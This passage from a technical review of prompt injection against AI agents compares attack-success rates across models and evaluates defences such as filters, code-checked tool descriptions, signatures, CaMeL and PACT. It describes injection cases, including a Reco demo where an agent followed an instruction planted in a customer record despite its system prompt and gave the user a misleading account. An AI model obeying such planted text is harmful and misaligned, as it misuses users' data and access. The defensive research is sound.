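| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended reasoning | One attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% attack success |
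| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended reasoning | Up to 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% attack success |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended reasoning | Up to 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% attack success |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacks that adapt | 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% attack success |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, attacks that adapt | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% attack success |
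| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injection | OpenAI's own test | 99.99% robustness |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | OpenAI's own test | 97.13% robustness |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's report on the model's February 2026 system card. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from Digital Applied (2026), a company blog. Cross (2026) reported the OpenAI figures in October in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

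Some of these comparisons are reasonable. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on the same coding test. Opus 4.6 was much easier to attack through a graphical interface than in a coding environment. GPT-6 Sol resisted direct injection better than indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 was also weaker against indirect injection. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads other people's text.

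The coding rate was 0 percent for Opus 4.6 and 2.09 percent for Opus 4.8, but the newer model wasn't necessarily worse, because the attacks may have become harder between the two cards. Subtracting 97.13 from 100 gives 2.87 percent for GPT-6 Sol, which can't be compared with Fable 5's 0.41 percent because the two companies used different attacks and possibly different units. Fable 5's rate in the cross-framework study was also 0.4 percent, but this is a coincidence, since one test involved coding and the other mostly poisoned tool descriptions.

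Even within one company, a model's rank can depend on the test. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, reports the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But on coding and computer-use safety tests, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark. Rates from a new benchmark can't be added to a trend line drawn from an old one, even if the new benchmark is better.

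All of these models have successors, and the older rates may not hold for them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both date from November.

### From one attempt to many

A low rate per attempt adds up when an attacker can keep trying. With $n$ independent attempts, each succeeding with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

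$$P_n = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For an illustration, take three rates from the cross-framework study and treat each as the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (Claude Fable 5) | 3.9% | 18.2% | 55.1% |
| 1.5% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 14.0% | 53.0% | 95.1% |
| 12.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 73.7% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

At a success rate of 0.4 percent per attempt, the attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 173 attempts, and at 1.5 percent after about 46. It therefore matters whether a reported rate counts individual attempts or whole scenarios. If Fable 5's 0.41 percent is the share of individual attempts that worked, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56 percent of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the chance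 of success after 200 attempts is 0.41 percent.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be far off. For Opus 4.6, with a success rate of 17.8 percent per attempt, it predicts a 78.6 percent chance of at least one success after about eight attempts, but reaching that level took 200 attempts in Anthropic's test.

One likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. As an extreme case, suppose 17.8 percent of tasks always fail to the first attack and the rest never do. The rate for one attempt is 17.8 percent, and the rate after 200 attempts is still 17.8 percent. More generally, if the success probability $p_i$ varies from task to task, then

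$$\operatorname{mean}\left[1 - (1-p_i)^n\right] \;\leq\; 1 - \left(1 - \operatorname{mean}[p_i]\right)^n,$$

so the simple formula overstates the risk when tasks differ and the attacker doesn't improve. Repeating the same text may achieve particularly little. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole experiment twice, 93.5 percent of the combinations had the same outcome both times.

An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula implies, because $p$ rises from one attempt to the next. The formula therefore isn't a safe upper limit or a forecast.

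If assistants read a poisoned document in $n$ separate sessions, and the attack has probability $p$ of succeeding in each, the expected number of successful attacks is $np$, even if the outcomes aren't independent. At a success rate of 0.4 percent, if 1,000 users' assistants each read the document once, the expected number is four. The successes might all come in one week after a change to the model, with none in the months before, but this clustering doesn't change the expected number.

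## Can better models, filters or verified descriptions close the gap?

Most defences against injected instructions either change the model or check text before the model reads it. They try to lower the attack success rate, but still let the model decide which tools to call.

### Training models to resist

A trained model has to recognize when an instruction comes from a source with no right to give it. After OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on its ranking of sources, paid human attackers still succeeded on 11.7 percent of tasks. The rate was 7.1 percent when Guo and colleagues added a monitor, a second run of the same model that read the conversation and checked whether the reply broke the ranking. An automated attacker that learned from its failures still became more successful over time, though more slowly with the monitor.

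How much the retrained model improved depended on the test. It reached a perfect score on OpenAI's own fixed set of injections, but rose only from 88 to 91 percent on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark.

Training a model to resist instructions can also make it a worse assistant. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that looked forbidden in the training, and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these examples out, the average robustness score rose from 94.1 to 95.7 percent, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0 to 83.1 percent and the helpfulness score from 77.3 to 61.3 percent. This model would have ranked higher on a test that measured only robustness to attacks. Even the version trained on all the examples scored slightly lower on a measure of user preference, falling from 0.46 to 0.40.

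Anthropic reports low rates for its recent models. In a test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Anthropic found that, within agent safety, Opus 5 had improved most in resisting prompt injection. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. That is a strong result, but it doesn't establish a rate of zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true rate as high as

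$$1 - 0.05^{1/129} \approx 2.3\%$$

would produce no successes one time in twenty. Real attackers also choose their attacks rather than sampling them at random. OpenAI, which argues for limiting what a misled agent can do, conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Newer models are not always more resistant to injected instructions. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly under a reassuring headline. The reviewers found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

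In September, Mythos 5.1 became Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. But the model's *System Card* (2026) also reports that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Although this finding comes from a general audit of the model's behaviour rather than an injection test, it matters for cases like the refund email, where the danger is a false claim of approval, not an instruction.

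The evidence is also weak for long conversations. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) notes that the main tests of the ranking mostly score only whether the final answer complies. Failures are harder to study in realistic conversations, where many turns can separate a rule from the instruction that conflicts with it, as can happen when an agent makes dozens of rounds of tool calls.

### Marking outside text as data

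A host can put markers around a tool result or repeat the user's instruction after it. Both measures give the model a clue about which text to follow, but neither checks anything, so their effect depends on whether the model acts on the clue. That is why the results vary so much, from the large effect of Han's warning about a malicious tool to the small effect of ASIDE's rotated embeddings on the harder set of injection tests.

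Guo and colleagues tested the reminder on both the original and retrained versions of GPT-5-Mini. It made the original model more robust but slightly less capable. The retrained model had less to gain, and the added safeguards they tested on it generally improved robustness a little while reducing capability by more. Some made both worse. A reminder that helps one model may therefore be a poor choice for its successor.

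Marking also suits tool results better than tool descriptions, because the model has to follow a description to use the tool. Song, Dai and Tao (2026) point out in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* that hosts usually load descriptions as privileged context, where defences built for untrusted data often work poorly.

### Filters and false alarms

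A filter classifies text before the model acts on it, so the host can block or flag anything that looks like an injection. Song and colleagues tested several filters using only the descriptions of 503 tools, of which 377 were poisoned and 126 were clean.

PromptArmor prompts a language model to find injected instructions. A simpler filter gives a similar prompt to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. DataSentinel, which comes in two sizes, gives a specially trained model a secret string to repeat alongside the suspect text. The filter treats a missing string in the output as a sign that the text diverted the model. A perplexity filter measures how improbable the wording is and flags unnatural-looking text.

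How useful a flag is depends on how common poisoned tools are. If a share $\pi$ of all tools is poisoned, and a filter misses a share $m$ of those and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the clean ones, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)a}.$$

The last column of the table applies this formula with an invented but not unreasonable figure of one poisoned tool in a hundred.

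| Filter | Poisoned tools missed | Clean tools flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 60.7% | 1.6% | 20% |
| DataSentinel, large | 75.1% | 0.8% | 24% |
| DataSentinel, small | 65.3% | 14.3% | 2% |
| Question to Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 91.3% | 1% |
| Perplexity filter | 100.0% | 0.0% | No flags |

Asking Qwen3-8B was the most accurate of the five methods, at 77.1 percent, but only because three quarters of the test tools were poisoned, so flagging every tool would have scored about 75 percent. The perplexity filter caught nothing because the injected instructions were in ordinary, fluent English.

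The comparison puts these filters at a disadvantage because their designers built them mainly for other kinds of text. PromptArmor is also meant to remove injections, and this test didn't measure removal. The low false-alarm rates are uncertain too, since 1.6 percent of 126 tools is only two.

Jamshidi and colleagues measured how filtering affects an agent's behaviour. They built a simulated office assistant with tools for email, documents and scheduling, and subtly altered the tools' descriptions. One defence used a second language model to vet the descriptions, and another applied fixed rules.

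| Defence | Unsafe tool calls | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 7% |
| Signed descriptions | 29% | 9% |
| Fixed rules | 27% | 14% |
| Vetting by a second model | 22% | 19% |
| All three together | 15% | 22% |

Vetting was the most effective single defence, but it also caused the most false alarms. Another table in the same paper gives its false-alarm rate as 28 percent. With all three defences, about one in seven calls was still unsafe, and more than one in five harmless requests set off an alarm. People who see that many false alarms may well start approving everything, as many testers of Claude Code did.

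Most of these figures come from attacks that did not change in response to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined published defences and found that attackers who adapted could get past most of them.

### Writing the description from the code

A filter that reads only a tool's description cannot reliably determine whether an odd instruction belongs there. The tool's code can often settle this. TRUSTDESC, from April 2026, discards the developer's description and generates a new one from the code.

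It first finds the function that runs when a host calls the tool, then follows every call from there into the rest of the program. A language model then removes the code that this tool can never reach. In one example, a tool that searches for research papers shares a function with other tools. That function can filter by year, but the search tool never passes it a year. Without the pruning step, a model could easily write a description that wrongly listed a year filter.

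Next, a language model writes a summary of the tool, a list of what it can do and a description of its inputs. A developer could try to influence this step through the wording of the code, so TRUSTDESC first deletes all comments and shortens long names. Another model then removes promotional words from the remaining names.

Finally, TRUSTDESC tests the new description by turning each testable statement into a small task. An agent carries out the task with the real tool, and a model judges from the log whether the statement was true. According to one first draft, a spreadsheet tool adds the equals sign to a formula if the user leaves it out. When the agent left it out, the tool returned an error, so the final description has an instruction to include the sign.

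Ye and colleagues tested this on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. With the original descriptions, an agent completed 175 of 208 tasks, or 84.1 percent. With the new ones it completed 87.7 percent, averaged over the four models that wrote them. The paper's figure of 4.3 percent is the relative increase. The comparison may slightly favour TRUSTDESC, because a model wrote half of the tasks from the new descriptions, but the change at least did not lower the agent's completion rate. A new description cost about one cent and took 26 seconds with the cheapest commercial model, and the host needs only one per version of the tool.

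The researchers also collected seven published examples of poisoned tools, five with planted instructions and two with misleading praise. None of the instructions or praise appeared in the new descriptions, as one would expect from a method that never uses the developer's description. However, the sample was small, and the researchers compared the texts without running the attacks on an agent.

In a harder test, an automated attacker tried to mislead the writer by renaming parts of each tool's code over 15 rounds, so that an agent would prefer the altered tool to the original. If the names had no effect, the agent would pick each about half the time. It picked the altered tool between 44.7 and 67.4 percent of the time, with no upward trend. Ye and colleagues interpret this as resilience. The lack of an upward trend supports that reading, but the highest rate is well above one half.

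Better descriptions also had an unexpected safety benefit. The same spreadsheet tool refuses certain unsafe formulas, but its original description didn't say so. An agent given such a formula tried the tool, got an error and then wrote the formula with another tool that had no such check. When the new description included the restriction, the agent refused the task at the start. Such details don't always come through, though. When the researchers removed the security checks from a tool and offered both versions, the agent still chose the weaker one 41.6 percent of the time.

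The method needs the source code and assumes the code itself is not malicious. Ye and colleagues dropped eight of the 20 servers they first sampled because these ran remotely or required a paid account. A company that connects to someone else's hosted server usually can't see the code, and even published code may differ from what the server runs.

### Comparing the description with the code

Song and colleagues keep the developer's description and check it against the tool's code. In their November 2026 method, a language model receives the tool's name, main code and any helper functions, and summarizes what the code does. It then compares this summary with the description and outputs yes if they match or no if they don't. If the description contains an action or requirement that the code doesn't support, the output should be no, and the method labels the tool as injected. A calculator whose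 description gave directions for sending email would fail, because nothing in its code sends email.

The two steps are meant to keep the description from influencing the summary. But the prompts printed in the paper ask for the summary and the verdict in one reply, so the model may have seen the suspect description throughout. In two of the test cases, the planted instruction diverted the checking model itself, which failed to give a usable answer.

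With Qwen3-14B as the checker, the method was right 93.8 percent of the time. It missed 3.5 percent of the poisoned tools and wrongly flagged 12.7 percent of the clean ones. The paper's review of individual errors gives slightly different figures of 16 misses (4.2 percent) and 15 false alarms (11.9 percent). The method did far better than the filters that saw only the description, although it also had more information.

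The checking model makes a large difference. Phi-4 missed about as few attacks as Qwen3-14B but flagged 31.0 percent of the clean tools. Vicuna-7B, an old model, missed 98.1 percent of the attacks. All five models tested had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so a frontier model might do better.

False alarms remain a problem. If one tool in a hundred were poisoned, only about 7 percent of the tools this method flagged would be poisoned. In 14 of the 15 false alarms, the description overstated what the code did, which was also the most common fault in the survey of Python servers. Developers would want to know about such mismatches, but a host that treated every one as an injection would wrongly flag many honest developers' tools.

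The opposite error is also possible. A tool that harms the user would pass if its description matched its code. Song and colleagues tested only tools with harmless code, so their results don't show how the method would handle code written to deceive the checker.

### Signatures and fixed versions

Both methods check a description at one moment, and the server can send a different one the next day. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose to prevent unnoticed changes with digital signatures. A developer signs the whole tool definition, including the description, the input format, the version number and the permissions the tool needs. The user's client then goes through these steps:

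1. It checks the signature against the developer's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
2. If the tool is new to the user, it asks for approval.
3. If the version number is the one the user approved, it compares a digital fingerprint of the definition with the stored one. Any difference means that someone changed the text without changing the number, and the client asks again.
4. If the version is newer, it asks the user to approve the new version. The host can set its own policy for older versions.
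5. After approval, it stores the version, the fingerprint and the permissions.

The proposal would stop a server from replacing an approved description without the user's knowledge. It comes with a working prototype but no measurements of how well it works against attacks. It also relies on users to read the new definition when the client asks, and it can't protect a user who approves a tool that is malicious from the start.

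A signature shows who wrote a text and that it hasn't changed, not that it is true or harmless. Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" to mean a tool impersonating a trusted one, which they say ETDI counters. A developer who puts a hostile instruction in their own tool's description can still sign it. In the office-assistant experiment, the system blocked 41.2 percent of poisoned descriptions without signing and only 47.0 percent with it.

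The code behind a signed description can also change. ETDI lets the developer include a fingerprint of the tool's programming interface, so changing the interface would require a new version. But a server's behavior can change while its interface stays the same, as DBHub's did between two releases.

After comparing agents with and without MCP, Maloyan and Namiot proposed AttestMCP, an extension that signs more than descriptions. A certificate, issued by a company such as the host's maker, lists which MCP features a server may use. Every message carries a code that ties it to that server, along with a time and a one-time number that prevent anyone from replaying it. When a server requests text from the host's model, the request carries a label showing its origin. The user must approve any flow of data from one server to another.

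| Attack | Success with MCP | Success with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in retrieved content | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool result | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Attack that crosses from one server to another | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Attack through sampling | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The added delay was small, typically 8.3 milliseconds per message and less once the client had checked a server's certificate. But signatures alone can't explain the whole fall from 52.8 to 12.4 percent. When an honest server retrieves a document containing an injected instruction, its certificate is valid and its message is authentic, yet the success rate for this attack fell by more than half. The approval step is the most likely reason, but Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that people may click "Allow" out of habit. They also did not test ways to get around AttestMCP.

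Adoption would be a problem too. During the transition, AttestMCP would by default accept servers without certificates and only warn the user. If most servers remained without certificates, users would keep that default and gain little.

### An honest tool with someone else's text

Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the remaining 12.4 percent to instructions in content that servers had retrieved legitimately, and think the protocol cannot solve this problem. The notes server is an example. TRUSTDESC would describe `read_note` as a tool that returns the text of a note with a given title, and Song and colleagues' method would find that this description matches the code. The developer could sign the description and never change it, and every message could carry a valid certificate. When the assistant called the tool, it would still receive Monday's notes with the visitor's line about Maya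 in them.

Only defences that inspect the result itself can still help. A filter could flag the line, but one that receives only the notes must give the same answer whether the user asked for a summary or delegated the follow-ups. The model also receives the user's request, so it is better placed to judge the line, provided it keeps to that request.

In a demonstration by the security company Reco, Claude Fable 5 followed an instruction planted in a customer's record, although its system prompt said to treat such records as data, never to follow instructions in them and to flag any it found. The user had asked for a follow-up message to the customer, and a note in the record told the agent to look up an unrelated company's deals. The model ran the query and told the user it was checking for an existing deal with that company. The record and the query tool both worked as intended. This is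 one example from a vendor that sells protection, so it doesn't show how often the model fails.

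## Can the decision about trust be moved out of the model?

In Reco's demonstration, the agent had permission to run the unwanted query, so nothing else blocked it once the model had decided to run it. A designer who expects such failures can limit what a misled agent is able to do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) explains this approach by comparing an agent to a customer-service worker.

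### Sources, sinks and dropped privileges

A company lets its customer-service staff give refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie to or threaten the staff, and sometimes this will work. So the company also uses software that caps refunds and flags likely phishing emails, which limits how much anyone can gain by deceiving one worker.

OpenAI chose this comparison because the most effective attacks on agents now resemble the tricks that work on people. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack, an email that read like routine office correspondence. It got ChatGPT to send an employee's name and address to an outside system in half the tests. A filter would have to recognize such an email as deceptive, often without the facts needed to check its claims.

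OpenAI combines this view with source-sink analysis, an older method from software security. A source is a way to influence the agent, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the notes-and-mail example, the shared notes are a source and `send_email` is a sink. The user's task needs both, so the designer can't remove either and must control what passes between them.

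A web link is also a sink. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a link's address can contain private information and that websites commonly record the addresses visitors request. OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard tries to detect when a request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI says most attacks fail before this point because the model refuses, but it gives no figures for how often Safe Url catches the rest.

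A stricter rule came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, and David C recommends it for its simplicity. While a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. If the context contains text from $k$ outside parties, the agent may do only what the user and all of them could do:

$$P_{\text{agent}} = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_1 \cap \dots \cap P_k$$

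The visitor to Monday's meeting can't send email from the user's account, so once the assistant has read the notes, it can't either. Like Schneider's ban on sending after reading, this stops both the unwanted email to Maya and the one the user asked for. Researchers have made some of the blocked tasks possible again by splitting the agent so that the part that can send email never reads the notes.

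### How CaMeL works

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, one with tools and one without. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it handles a request:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside content, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
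2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from outside text, such as a date in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns the value in a structured form.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

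For the first two runs of the notes-and-mail example, simplified plans might look like this:

```python
# The user asks for the notes to go to Maya
notes = read_note("Monday's budget meeting")
send_email(to="maya@example.com",
           subject="Notes from Monday's budget meeting",
           body=notes)

# The user asks for a summary
notes = read_note("Monday's budget meeting")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarize these notes.", notes)
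show(summary)
```

The second program contains no `send_email` call, and the visitor's line can't add one because the model that writes programs never reads the notes. The line can still distort the summary. In the first run, the line reaches Maya as part of the notes but can't change who receives them.

The tags matter when a planned call takes a value from outside text. If the user had asked the assistant to email everyone who attended, the quarantined model would have to extract the addresses from the notes, where the visitor could have added one. The tags would show that the addresses came from the notes, but only a policy that checks the tags could stop the email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar program, in which the recipient comes from untrusted text and keeps its untrusted label until the policy check. The email is still sent, because the policy only requires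 the subject and body to be trusted.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the whole plan before any tool runs. Their software maps the program's possible paths and looks for one that breaks a rule, such as a message to an untrusted recipient. If it finds one, the privileged model can repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

CaMeL stops nearly all injections in published tests, but it also prevents agents from completing many ordinary tasks. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reports a re-run of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 user tasks. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 42.3 percent of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 46.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while undefended agents completed 82.5 and 86.6 percent. No attack succeeded against CaMeL. With Sonnet 4.5, none succeeded against the undefended agent either, so for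 that model and that fixed set of attacks, CaMeL lowered task completion by 40 percentage points with no measured gain in security. Its guarantee would matter more against attacks that the model had not learned to resist.

CaMeL is also slow. According to *ToolFence* (2026), one task may involve writing the program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

The design has another gap when used with MCP, because the privileged model has to read tool descriptions to write its program. A poisoned description therefore reaches the one component that the design is meant to keep away from outside text, so a host would still need a way to verify descriptions.

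### Six patterns and what each gives up

CaMeL is one of several ways to restrict an agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six, all based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What can still go wrong |
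|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Any step that depends on a result | The model picks the wrong action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | New steps in response to what it reads | Outside text changes what goes into a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Reading documents together | A document gets itself misclassified |
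| Dual model | The model with tools handles outside values only by reference | Planning based on the text itself | The values are false |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Steps that the program doesn't provide for | Outside text changes the content of an email |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Details of the request that the reply might need | Text that remains in the context affects the reply |

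Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can give reliable safety guarantees, so they recommend building narrower agents. A narrow agent is enough for a chatbot that only has to point customers to the right page. For an assistant that handles email and a calendar, they consider three of their design patterns: plan-then-execute, dual model and code-then-execute. With any of the three, an injection in the calendar could still change the text of a message the user wanted to send.

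### Checking each argument

A planned email to Maya can safely contain text from the notes, as long as the notes don't determine who gets it. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, May 2026) presents a defence based on this distinction. Its monitor, PACT, lets the agent change its plan after every tool result. Just before a call runs, PACT checks the provenance of each argument, the record of where its value came from.

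PACT gives each argument one of six roles. Targets, commands and credentials are sensitive. A target determines where something goes, such as a recipient or a web address. Content, such as the body of an email, may come from outside. Selectors pick out an object, and controls change how a tool behaves.

Every value has a set of origins $O$ and a trust level $\tau$. From highest to lowest, the levels are trusted constants, the user's words, tool output and external content. When the agent combines two values, the result keeps both sets of origins and the lower trust level:

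$$\text{merge}\big((O_1,\tau_1),(O_2,\tau_2)\big) = \big(O_1 \cup O_2,\ \min(\tau_1,\tau_2)\big)$$

Rewriting or summarizing a stranger's text doesn't make it more trustworthy. PACT allows a call only if every argument meets the trust level its role requires and has no forbidden origin. It checks one call at a time, based on what has already happened, so the undecidability proof doesn't rule it out.

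If PACT treats the notes as external content and requires a recipient to come from the user or a trusted constant, it handles the two identical emails to Maya differently.

| Run | Origin of the address | Origin of the body | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for the notes to go to Maya | User | Notes | Allow |
| The user asks only for a summary | Notes | Notes | Block |
| The user delegates the follow-ups in the notes | Notes | Notes | Block |

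A check that received only the message $m$ had to treat the first two runs alike. PACT's check also receives the provenance $p$, which the host records outside the model. For the first two runs,

$$m_1 = m_2 \quad\text{but}\quad p_1 \neq p_2,$$

so $f(m_1, p_1)$ and $f(m_2, p_2)$ can differ. Like any check based only on origins, PACT still blocks the third run, where the user wanted the email.

PACT has an optional level at which a trusted procedure can approve a value that would otherwise fail. A company directory lookup would be one such procedure, but it would approve Maya's address in the second run too. Asking the user could distinguish between the two runs.

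The origin of an address also doesn't show why the agent is using it. If the user had given Maya's address earlier in the conversation for another email, it would count as the user's in the second run too. Fan and colleagues exclude such cases, in which the model uses trusted values with the wrong tool. They also exclude harmful text in an argument that may contain outside content.

### What PACT achieved

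Fan and colleagues tested PACT on AgentDojo with five models. With the three they call strongest, PACT blocked every attack and completed 38.1 to 46.4 percent of the user tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, PACT | Attacks blocked, no defence | Attacks blocked, CaMeL and PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
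| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% | 100% |

The gain in completed tasks is substantial, but the security result is based on few cases. The test used 27 injection tasks, and judging by the percentages, one to three of them succeeded against the undefended agents. Even if the true success rate of attacks against PACT were about 10 percent, 27 random attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. For the other two models, the paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of attacks that PACT blocked, with 96.3 percent in the text and 100 percent in the results table.

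The comparison with CaMeL also depends on how Fan and colleagues interpret it. They describe CaMeL as judging a call as a whole, which would force it to block an email with outside text in the body. But CaMeL's policies receive the tags of each argument, so a developer could write a rule that restricts only the recipient. Tests of FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data by origin, also disagree, though they used different models and implementations. Fan and colleagues found fairly high task completion and almost no improvement in security, while *Trident* reports that FIDES, in its strict mode, completed few tasks and stopped nearly every attack.

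### Why correct origins matter so much

In a separate test of 17 scenarios, Fan and colleagues gave PACT the correct role and origin of every value. PACT allowed all nine legitimate calls and blocked all eight attacks. A simplified version of CaMeL also blocked all eight attacks, but it blocked six of the nine legitimate calls too.

In the AgentDojo test, PACT had to work out roles and origins automatically. It generated rules for 74 tools from their names, arguments and descriptions. To find a value's origin, it searched for an exact match in earlier text, then applied fixed rules, and finally used a language model for the unclear cases. On 20 real MCP tools, it identified 87.1 percent of the roles and 77.4 percent of the origins correctly.

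These errors add up, because PACT has to judge every argument in a call. If role errors and origin errors were independent, both would be right for

$$0.871 \times 0.774 \approx 67\%$$

of arguments, and for all three arguments of `send_email` about 31 percent of the time. This is only an illustration, and many errors do no harm. When the origin of a sensitive argument is unclear, PACT assumes low trust, which may block a good call but won't let a bad one through. The dangerous error is to give a tool's output too much trust.

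How well PACT blocks attacks depends more on the kind of labeling error than on the number of errors. In a controlled test, it still blocked 88 percent of attacks when half of all roles were wrong at random, but only 40 percent when every target was mislabeled as content.

Wrong origins explain only part of the drop from perfect performance to 38–46 percent, though. The 17 scenarios tested only whether PACT made the right decision about a call, while in AgentDojo the model also had to complete the task. Without any defence, the three models completed only 46 to 60 percent of tasks, so PACT itself lowered their scores by 4 to 13 percentage points.

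### When outside content should decide the next step

Most AgentDojo tasks suit a design that plans ahead. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes, while *Trident*, using a broader definition, counts 20. Either way, the benchmark contains few requests like "take care of the follow-ups".

Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks in which the agent always has to change its plan along the way and some outside instructions are helpful, such as a request to log in before checkout. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four main models. Without a defence, the three commercial models of the four completed 52 to 60 percent. The researchers told the agents not to ask for confirmation, so the result doesn't show what CaMeL could do with a user's help.

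Training the model to resist injections gave a different balance between completing tasks and stopping attacks. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way, completed 53 percent of the tasks while under attack, but 9 percent of the attacks succeeded.

*Trident* reports a similar failure on ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks. In 43 of them, outside content determines part of the plan. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed the task in only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its policy denied a call because it depended on untrusted data, even though the call contained nothing from the attacker. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract the information the program needed.

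The Trident system tries to give outside content limited influence over the plan. In one example, a user asks the agent to handle whatever a caterer's email requests and to pay from the team's account. One model plans without ever reading the email. A second reads it but can only send the planner answers from a fixed set, such as whether there is an invoice. A third writes the rules from the user's request and other trusted inputs. Ordinary software checks everything the three models produce.

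That software also counts the information that reaches the planner. A yes-or-no answer costs one bit, and a choice among $k$ options costs $\log_2 k$ bits. With a budget of $\beta$ bits for answers and $\sigma$ for signals such as a failed call, an attacker can bring about at most

$$2^{\beta+\sigma}$$

different sequences of actions, if everything else stays the same. With a budget of zero, the attacker can't change the sequence at all. But typical ReplanInject runs used at least 24 bits, which allows about 17 million sequences. A single bit can be enough to select a harmful action if the rules permit it. The limits on what the planner reads, the rules and the user's approval therefore provided most of the protection in these tests.

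Under attack, Trident completed 54 to 74 percent of the ReplanInject tasks, depending on the model. If the user granted every approval request, 3.4 to 4.8 percent of attacks succeeded, and the strongest attack designed against Trident raised this to 10 percent with GPT-4.1. If the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, none succeeded. Real users will fall between these two cases, and Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts suggests that many users would fail to catch the attacker's requests.

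On the hardest tasks, where the choice of actions depended on the content, Trident still completed only 22 to 41 percent of attacked runs. Three tasks were little more than instructions to do what an email asks. On those, 14 to 28 percent of attacks succeeded if the user approved everything, because the attacker's instruction looked like the ones the user wanted the agent to follow.

### Who writes the rules

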